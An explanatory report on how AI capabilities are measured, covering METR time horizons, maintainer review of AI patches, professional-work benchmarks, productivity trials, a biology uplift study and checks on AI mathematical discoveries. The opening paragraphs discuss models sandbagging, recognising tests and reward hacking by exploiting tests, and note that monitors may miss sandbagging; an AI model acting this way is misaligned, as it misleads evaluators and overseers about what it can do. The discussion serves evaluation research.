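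Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to rule out than reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in an agent's output, such as the code that exploits a test. METR (2025), which collected run records to test automatic monitors, thinks some sandbagging cannot be detected from the records at all. A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such recognition than GPT-6 Astra. Recognising a test makes a model's failure harder to interpret, though it does not mean that the model underperformed deliberately.

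Because of these gaps, evaluators look for other reasons to believe that an ability is absent. METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on earlier OpenAI models partly because of its time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR also believed that OpenAI had not changed the model's architecture, the incentives in its training or what the model could act on in ways that would matter for the risk. Such a change would have made an unexpected jump in ability more likely.

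AISI describes even its positive results as the minimum a model can do. It spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, at a median time of about 15 hours and cost of $168. According to Engadget, AISI thinks these models can probably do more than its tests have shown.

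## Does a test score predict success on real tasks?

Even a sound, well-run test measures only how often a system succeeds on that test's tasks. A company that wants to hand work to an agent needs to know how often it will succeed on the company's own tasks, which may have incomplete instructions and no automatic check. METR's time horizon helps relate test results to such work by expressing them as a length of human working time.

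### From test results to a time horizon

METR starts by finding out how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that takes one person 2 hours and another 8 hours counts as a 4-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

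Once METR has the results of the agent's six runs per task, corrected for reward hacking, it fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%.

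Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the predicted success rate is 77%. For a 16-hour task it is 23%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings:

4 hours / 2^2.31 ≈ 0.81 hours, or about 48 minutes

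A customer who needs the agent to succeed 80% of the time should therefore expect it to do so only on tasks of up to about 48 minutes. With the same slope, the 99% horizon would be about 71 seconds. METR does not publish horizons at that level because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also change the result.

A 4-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, though people sometimes read it as meaning that an agent can work alone for 4 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

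### How well a time horizon carries over to other work

Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. When METR studied other fields, it found similar exponential growth but different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 4-hour horizon on METR's tasks is therefore little evidence that a model can do bookkeeping tasks that take a person 4 hours.

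The people METR times also know little about the projects beforehand. METR compares them to new employees or freelance contractors, and thinks its times are probably longer than a professional would need for similar work in a familiar setting. So a 4-hour horizon may correspond to much less than 4 hours of an experienced employee's work. The times could also be too short, because METR leaves out failed attempts, and the people who failed might have needed the longest.

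In a discussion on Transformer, critics predicted that people with different incentives would have finished METR's original tasks sooner. If every human completion time were twice as long as it should be, every model's time horizon would halve, but the models would keep the same order and rate of improvement. One critic therefore went too far in arguing that the results should not change anyone's beliefs at all. The objection about incentives would be more serious if the errors were larger for long tasks than for short ones, since that would distort the measured rate of improvement.

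Human times are least certain for long tasks. METR's January 2026 update used 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least 8 hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of those. It estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR moved from its earlier set of 170 tasks to the new one, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributed most of these changes to the new tasks and random variation between runs. It has since corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January figures are not final.

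METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the point where its success curve crosses 50% lies beyond nearly all the data, so small changes in a few results can shift the estimate a lot. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, as described above, also depended heavily on how METR scored cheating.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, because they are self-contained and a program can check the answers. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and two of its studies examined what happens when people judge the results instead of a program.

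### When people judge the code

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects that had featured in METR's trial of developers' productivity. The projects' developers had needed between 20 minutes and 4 hours for each issue. The agent did not see the tests that the developers had written, and its code passed them 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19 points.

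METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand. They looked for errors in the main function, missing tests or documentation, bad formatting and other problems that would stop a project from accepting the code. They judged none of the patches ready to merge. Four had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation.

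The work still had some value despite these faults. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had averaged. The estimate is rough because METR's staff made it, rather than the developers, and only four patches had passed. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR used a basic harness that it had not adapted to either project.

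METR had estimated a horizon of about an hour for the same model on its main tasks, so a 38% success rate on issues that averaged 1.3 hours is about what one would expect. The horizon predicted fairly well how often the agent's code would work, but not how often developers could use it without changes.

METR's 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified patches is stronger evidence because the reviewers were maintainers who decide which patches to accept for the projects. The AI patches came from five models and covered 95 issues. In the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the automatic tests, and METR counted all others as rejected. METR separately checked failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

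To correct for strict or inconsistent reviews, METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rates for model patches by 0.68, the share of human patches the maintainers had accepted. The test scores need no correction because the human patches all passed the automatic tests. For example, if a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of issues and the maintainers accept its patches on 30%, the gap is 30 points. Dividing 30% by 0.68 gives 44%, which reduces the gap to 16 points. In the study, the average gap was 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 after it.

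The correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. But they may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already in the projects' code. If that made them more lenient, the 68% acceptance rate for human patches is too high and the corrected AI rates are too low. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches. If we treat them as independent draws, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so the corrected value of a 34% raw rate could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty.

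Some of the rejected patches may have needed only small changes, which the agents had no chance to make after a review. But many needed larger changes. METR asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being acceptable, and even when it counted every patch that was more than 80% of the way there, the models' scores were only about half their automatic scores. The agents might well have fixed these patches if someone had pointed out the problems.

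METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents because missing tests were the most common fault among the patches that passed in its 2025 comparison. The average human solution was also much shorter, at about 17 lines compared with more than 500 in the 2025 comparison. These differences help explain why the maintainers accepted many of the patches that passed the tests, while METR's staff accepted none in the earlier study.

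The gap also varied by project. After the correction, it was about 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and 43 points for pytest, a tool for testing Python code. The same agent may therefore be much more useful to one team than to another with different standards.

METR also calculated time horizons from the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes if passing the tests counted as success, but about 8 minutes if the maintainers had to accept the patch. Both figures are imprecise because most issues in SWE-bench Verified fall within a narrow range of lengths. A horizon is of limited use to a software team without a description of what counted as success.

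### Tests based on professional work

Two benchmarks cover a much wider range of work, and both rely on people to judge the results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, uses tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based on their own work.

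Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare how the two work. The scores in the table come from later evaluations:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 projects, 10 of them public | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, 220 of them public |
| Origin | Freelance projects from the site Upwork | Tasks written by professionals |
| Usual output | Visual or audio work, such as 3D models and videos | Documents, spreadsheets and other office files |
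| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Judges | People asked to take a reasonable client's view | Experts who compare the AI's work with a professional's |
| Success | At least as good as the freelancer's work | Better than the professional's work, or a tie |
| GPT-5.5's score | 6.3% | 84.9% |

GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional on most GDPval tasks but on very few Remote Labor Index projects, even though the two definitions of success are almost the same. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives the GDPval score. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra does not include a GDPval score.

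The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. In one GDPval task, the agent has to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment, using a spreadsheet of prices and standards that the agent can find online. In one Remote Labor Index project, it has to make a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different stone, and realistic images of the ring in two kinds of gold. Models have generally been weaker at visual work than at text. The Remote Labor Index contains a lot of visual work because its makers chose projects whose results judges could inspect by looking or listening.

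Its projects also take people longer, which Brand and Burnham thought was another reason for the low scores. The median project takes about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI, which developed the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, and a minority of very long projects raises the average to 29 hours. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models do no worse on longer projects than on shorter ones. Models finish some projects that take a person hours, but still cannot do some that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. They have succeeded on few projects, so this pattern could change, but for now the Center does not calculate time horizons from the results.

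A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, is further evidence that the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of AI performance across different kinds of work. Its tasks come from banking, consulting and corporate law, and take experts about 2 hours on average. In February 2026 the best score on it was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval's longer tasks. Brand and Burnham note that the makers of APEX-Agents revised tasks to make them harder for AI models and placed them among many irrelevant files. The agents also had no web access.

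Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* has another explanation for the difference between the two larger benchmarks. It argues that GDPval gives models detailed instructions, while real freelance briefs leave more out. That may explain part of the gap, but Brand and Burnham report that reviewers checked that the instructions and materials for the Remote Labor Index projects were complete.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen quickly, from 2.5% (6 of 240 projects) at the index's launch in October 2025 to 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026) reported the new result as 16.1% in *Import AI 464* in July, but the Center for AI Safety's page now gives 15.8%. The difference is unimportant because the 95% interval for 240 projects is roughly 11% to 20%.

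Some of the rise came from better test conditions. In the first tests, agents had an hour per project and few of the programs they needed. By the time of the Fable 5 result, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and provided more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% with much the same setup, so Fable 5's lead over it is better evidence of progress in the models than the sixfold increase since launch.

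The choice of judge also has a large effect on the score. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall success rate for four earlier models matched the human judges' figure of about 3%. The automated judge gave the newer GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, almost three times the human figure, and gave Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3% from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current models are still poor at using 3D software. The automated judge ranked the models nearly correctly, so it can help compare them, but its scores greatly overstate how much of their work a client would accept.

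GDPval is harder for outsiders to check. amaarora (2025) points out in *GDPVAL* that OpenAI has published neither the full set of tasks nor the complete harness. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that is now past. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

A more basic limitation of both benchmarks is that the agent receives one set of instructions and returns one set of files. Employees can ask questions, respond to criticism and consider things the company has never written down. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to correspond to real usefulness, but they think even a near-perfect score would mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, not that AI can replace whole jobs. That is a reasonable reading of GPT-5.5's 84.9%.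 The 6.3% is a better guide for someone who wants to hand over a whole design project, though not for an office that mostly writes reports.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied a larger sample, with more than 6,000 tasks based on the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. They found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in small groups of tasks. All the tasks were text-based, so the visual projects in the Remote Labor Index may follow a different pattern.

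### One very large project

Some projects are far larger than anything in these benchmarks. In the July 2026 port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, AI agents converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days under one supervising engineer. A port is a new version of an existing program, for example in another programming language. To read all the converted code in 11 ten-hour days, the engineer would have had to read about 81 lines a minute, so one person cannot have checked most of it closely.

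If the new version works as well as the old one, the port disproves the claim that agents are useful only for small, isolated changes. But a single success is much weaker evidence about how often agents would succeed. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to choose a set of comparable programs in advance and report every result. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, which is a reason not to assume that the success rate is high.

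The port also does not show that agents have a time horizon of months or years, even if a person would need that long to do the same work. METR counts a task as long only if people cannot easily split it into independent parts, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A port lies somewhere between a thousand small tasks and one long one, because agents can convert many parts of a program at the same time, but the parts must work together at the end.

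A port is also easier to specify than most software projects. The new program should do what the old one does, so agents can run both on the same input and compare the results. A team building a new product has to decide what it should do, often by showing early versions to users and revising them.

The agents did much more by themselves if the engineer only started them and approved the results than if the engineer planned the conversion, divided up the work and rescued agents that got stuck. In the App Store trial, Kapoor and colleagues reported that the agent needed one avoidable human intervention. A similar account of the Bun port would make it much more useful for predicting what another team could do. But the maintainers' reviews of smaller patches suggest that code can pass its tests and still be hard to work with, and Bun's developers may not discover such problems until they need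 to change the code.

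## Do people who use the systems get the promised gain?

A company considering an AI system needs to know its uplift as well as its benchmark scores. Uplift is how much better or faster people do a task with the system than without it. To measure it, researchers run trials in which they randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results. They assign it randomly because people who chose for themselves would probably save AI for the tasks that suit it best.

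A capable system can still provide little uplift. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to fix a bug by hand. An agent needs 10 minutes to write a fix, and the developer needs 15 minutes to check it. If the fix is wrong, the developer starts again by hand. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average time in minutes is:

10 + 15 + (1 − p) × 60

An agent that is right half the time cuts the average task time from 60 minutes to 55, a saving of only 8%. One that is right 40% of the time raises the average to 61 minutes, so the developer would be faster without it. But an agent that never finishes a task could still save the developer an hour of searching through code.

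### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Early trials found that AI made software developers more productive. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI features cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials of 4,867 developers at three companies. Developers with an AI autocomplete tool finished 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

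A single assigned task may not resemble the rest of a developer's work, and the number of finished tasks can rise because people split the same work into smaller pieces. METR's researchers designed a trial to avoid both problems, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). They first asked 16 developers to list real tasks from their own open-source projects. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

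The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they were allowed to use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to work without AI.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

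Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five and against six, and the evidence on the other ten was mixed or absent. Many of the likely reasons were specific to this kind of work, so the result does not show that the tools were useless in other work.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because developers have since moved to much stronger models and to agents that do more of the work alone. It is also more consistent with the benchmark evidence than it first seemed, since a model with a time horizon of about an hour, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, should fail at many two-hour tasks. The finding about perception will probably hold for longer. These developers had just done the work, yet they misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points and got its direction wrong. A company's survey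 of satisfied users is therefore weak evidence that its product saves time.

### Why METR changed the experiment

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026 it announced that the data were unreliable and it would change the design. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove more people away.

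A trial can miss most of the gain from AI if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 36 hours to 16.4, a saving of 54%. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR considers its new estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds developers up. Developers returning from its earlier study took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a gain. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that people online still presented the update as new research showing an 18% productivity boost. Based on its conversations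 with developers, METR thinks AI probably sped them up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence for how much more.

The argument for a lower bound assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that. But they only need to be roughly right, and someone who mistakes a small loss for a small gain can probably still tell 2 hours from 20. Developers' refusal to work without AI shows how much they value it, but it doesn't measure the time they save.

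Agents have also made time harder to measure, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. METR's options include shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks, and having each developer work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last option makes it harder for developers to hold back tasks, but even fewer may agree to take part if they might have to give up AI altogether.

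### Time saved and value gained

Even an accurate measure of time saved can be misleading, because people take on different tasks once they have AI. METR (2026) illustrated this with an engineer who works 8 hours a day. Without AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for others to review and merge into a project) a day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

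The old day's work now takes 6 hours instead of 8, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 1.5. To calculate the gain in value, METR assumes that a day's work is worth √(documents × pull requests). The value then rises from 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, an uplift of 1.41. If people choose their tasks well and know how much AI helps with each one, then:

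uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The three measures can differ a lot. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from 5 hours to 1, the measures are 1.67, 2.24 and 3. People who report how much time AI saved them on their current work are usually giving the highest of the three. That work may include "Cadillac tasks", METR's name for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick.

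METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of its own staff's work with the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same tasks without AI. By that estimate, seven staff members worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain. It also checked eight pull requests by one person and found that the person would not have done about half of the work without AI.

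In early 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. The median answers were that AI made them 3 times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the value question was worded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

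### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

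AI may not have caused all of this increase, since other things at the company also changed. To account for this, he and his colleagues compared each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.

The average effect over all the months since each developer started using AI was smaller, at about 22%. Two stricter methods, which compared AI users only with people who had not yet started, gave estimates of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with experience. The study is good evidence of a gain, but the size of that gain is uncertain, partly because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

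A target can lead people to produce more of whatever the company counts. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't raising their count by splitting work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. However, the company put no limit on AI spending, so conditions were unusually favourable for AI. Even there, the effect was about 44% in newer code repositories but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in those created before 2022.

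Reviewers could not keep up with the new code. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that people commented on fell from 39% to about 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports something similar in open-source projects, where developers closed most pull requests written jointly by people and AI without an explicit review.

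The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses code that works and is hard to maintain, which was one reason maintainers rejected AI patches in METR's study. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from less careful checking, and the resulting problems could appear later.

### From written code to used software

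Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to the point where developers release software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the estimated effect of using autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

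| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak link" model, in which the stages that still depend on people limit overall output. For example, suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and can review up to 24 and test up to 30. If the team uses AI to write 40, it can still finish only 24, a gain of 20%. If it then hires more reviewers, testing will limit it to 30.

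In economic terms, the model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is low. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (an assumption for illustration), a production function with that elasticity is:

output = (0.5 × AI⁻³ + 0.5 × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

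Doubling the AI input while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%, and further increases can't raise it beyond that. AI can raise output further only if it also takes over some of the reviewing, testing and releasing, as it did with much of the reviewing at He and colleagues' company.

A gain in output can also fail to increase use. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but we can't tell which from the data.

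The 30% may understate the gain, because developers can put more features into each release. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. People may start using an AI tool just when they are about to do more work anyway, although Demirer and colleagues found no sign that adopters' output was already rising faster than their matches'.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

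Safety researchers also study uplift to find out whether AI could help people do harm. Language models do well on written tests of laboratory biology, which suggests that they could help an untrained person produce a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. The study randomly assigned them to have access to either the internet alone or both the internet and language models.

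Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to their multiplying it by about 2.6. If one more person with a language model had succeeded, the two groups would have had the same number of successes.

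Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its result is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help, though it is evidence against a very large effect.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without them. None of these differences was statistically significant. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

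The participants' records suggest why good test scores did not lead to more success. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Two in five people in the language-model group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

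The study used the leading models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are now more than a year old. Their safety classifiers were turned off. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, since newer models, better tools and more practised users could all increase the uplift. The study's tasks also left out some real obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

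### What slow adoption can show

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between what AI methods can do, the products that companies build with them, and how widely people adopt those products, each of which changes at its own pace. A new model may summarise medical records as soon as it is released, but a company still has to build a product that handles records safely, and hospitals have to buy it, train their staff and change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to electricity, which brought factories large gains only after decades, once owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around it. They therefore expect AI to change the economy slowly even if models improve quickly.

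Slow adoption is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Hospitals, for example, may avoid a capable model because of the law, the cost or old software. Suppose the chance of slow adoption is 80% if the model can do the work and 95% if it can't. An observer who was 50% confident that the model could do the work would still be about 46% confident after seeing slow adoption. A dangerous ability can also do harm without spreading through the economy, since one group that knows how to use it may be enough.

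Fast adoption is also weak evidence of ability. The developers in METR's first trial chose to use tools that slowed them down, and at He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months while pull requests rose only 1.7 times. Different kinds of data from real use therefore support different conclusions:

| Data from real use | What it shows about capability | What it shows about use |
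|---|---|---|
| Finished work that others can inspect, with a record of human help | The system can do that task with that much help | Little about how often people do such work |
| Success rates in users' own records | Success on the tasks people chose to give it, which are probably easier for AI than the rest | Which tasks people trust it with |
| Output before and after people start using AI | What people and AI produce together, if nothing else explains the change | How the gain varies between teams |
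| Number of users, spending, or share of code written by AI | Almost nothing | How widely and heavily people use it |
| Downloads of software made with AI | Little, because demand and marketing also matter | Whether the extra software finds users |

Low use is better evidence against a capability when little else keeps people from using the product. If people have free access to it, have had time to learn it and would gain from using it, but still go back to doing the task by hand, the product probably does that task badly. The problem may be in the harness rather than the model.

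## How are claims of scientific and mathematical discovery checked?

Nobody has an answer key for a discovery. When a company announces that its AI system has proved a theorem or found a new material, researchers have to work out for themselves whether the result is right, and a correct result can still be old, unimportant or mostly the work of a person. It helps to divide the claim into five questions:

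| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Is it correct? | A proof that experts or software have checked, or an experiment that others have repeated |
| Is it new? | A search of earlier work by people who know the field |
| Does it matter? | Specialists' views on whether they wanted the result and can use the ideas behind it |
| How much did people contribute? | Prompts, drafts and dated records of who knew what |
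| How many attempts failed? | A list of every problem the system tried, with the computing power spent on each |

### The Erdős problems that were already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom objected that this badly misrepresented the result. His site called a problem "open" if he did not know of a paper that solved it, and GPT-5 had found papers with solutions he had not known about. Weil deleted the post.

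The solutions were correct, so checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake. To catch it, someone had to know the literature, or at least what "open" meant on Bloom's site. Finding the solutions was still useful, because an old paper may solve an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős or using his wording, but it is evidence that GPT-5 is good at searching. A model that writes out a full proof and cites nothing may also be recalling a paper from its training data, so researchers have to check for earlier solutions then too.

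Later claims about Erdős problems have fared better. By September 2026 AI systems had contributed substantially to solving dozens of them, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*. One was the unit distance problem, which is to find the maximum number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved Erdős's conjecture, made about 80 years earlier, that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*. It is much easier to show that a solution is new when the problem is this famous, because specialists would probably have noticed an earlier one. For an obscure problem, the fact that nobody remembers a solution is weak evidence that none exists.

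### What a proof checked in Lean settles

Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical proofs, has made correctness easier to check. The author writes the definitions, theorem statement and proof as code. Lean breaks the proof into very small steps, and a short program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms of logic and mathematics. Reviewers also check that the author has not added extra axioms or used the keyword `sorry`, which allows a step to be skipped.

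If the proof checker accepts the code, the formal statement follows from the axioms, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the proof or how many wrong drafts came first.

The formal statement may still differ from the problem people wanted to solve. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. An author who forgets this may prove an easy theorem that looks like a hard one. A theorem can also be true only because no object meets its conditions.

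The checks in November 2026 on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis show how reviewers can rule out such mistakes. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would limit how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, which he had found with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read.

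A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after checking four things:

- The statement is right. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement. Reviewers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
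- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

Using several checkers guards against bugs in Lean itself. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another because they are written in different programming languages. Two of them also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers' acceptance of the proof is very strong evidence that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, probably stronger than a few referees could provide for a long handwritten proof.

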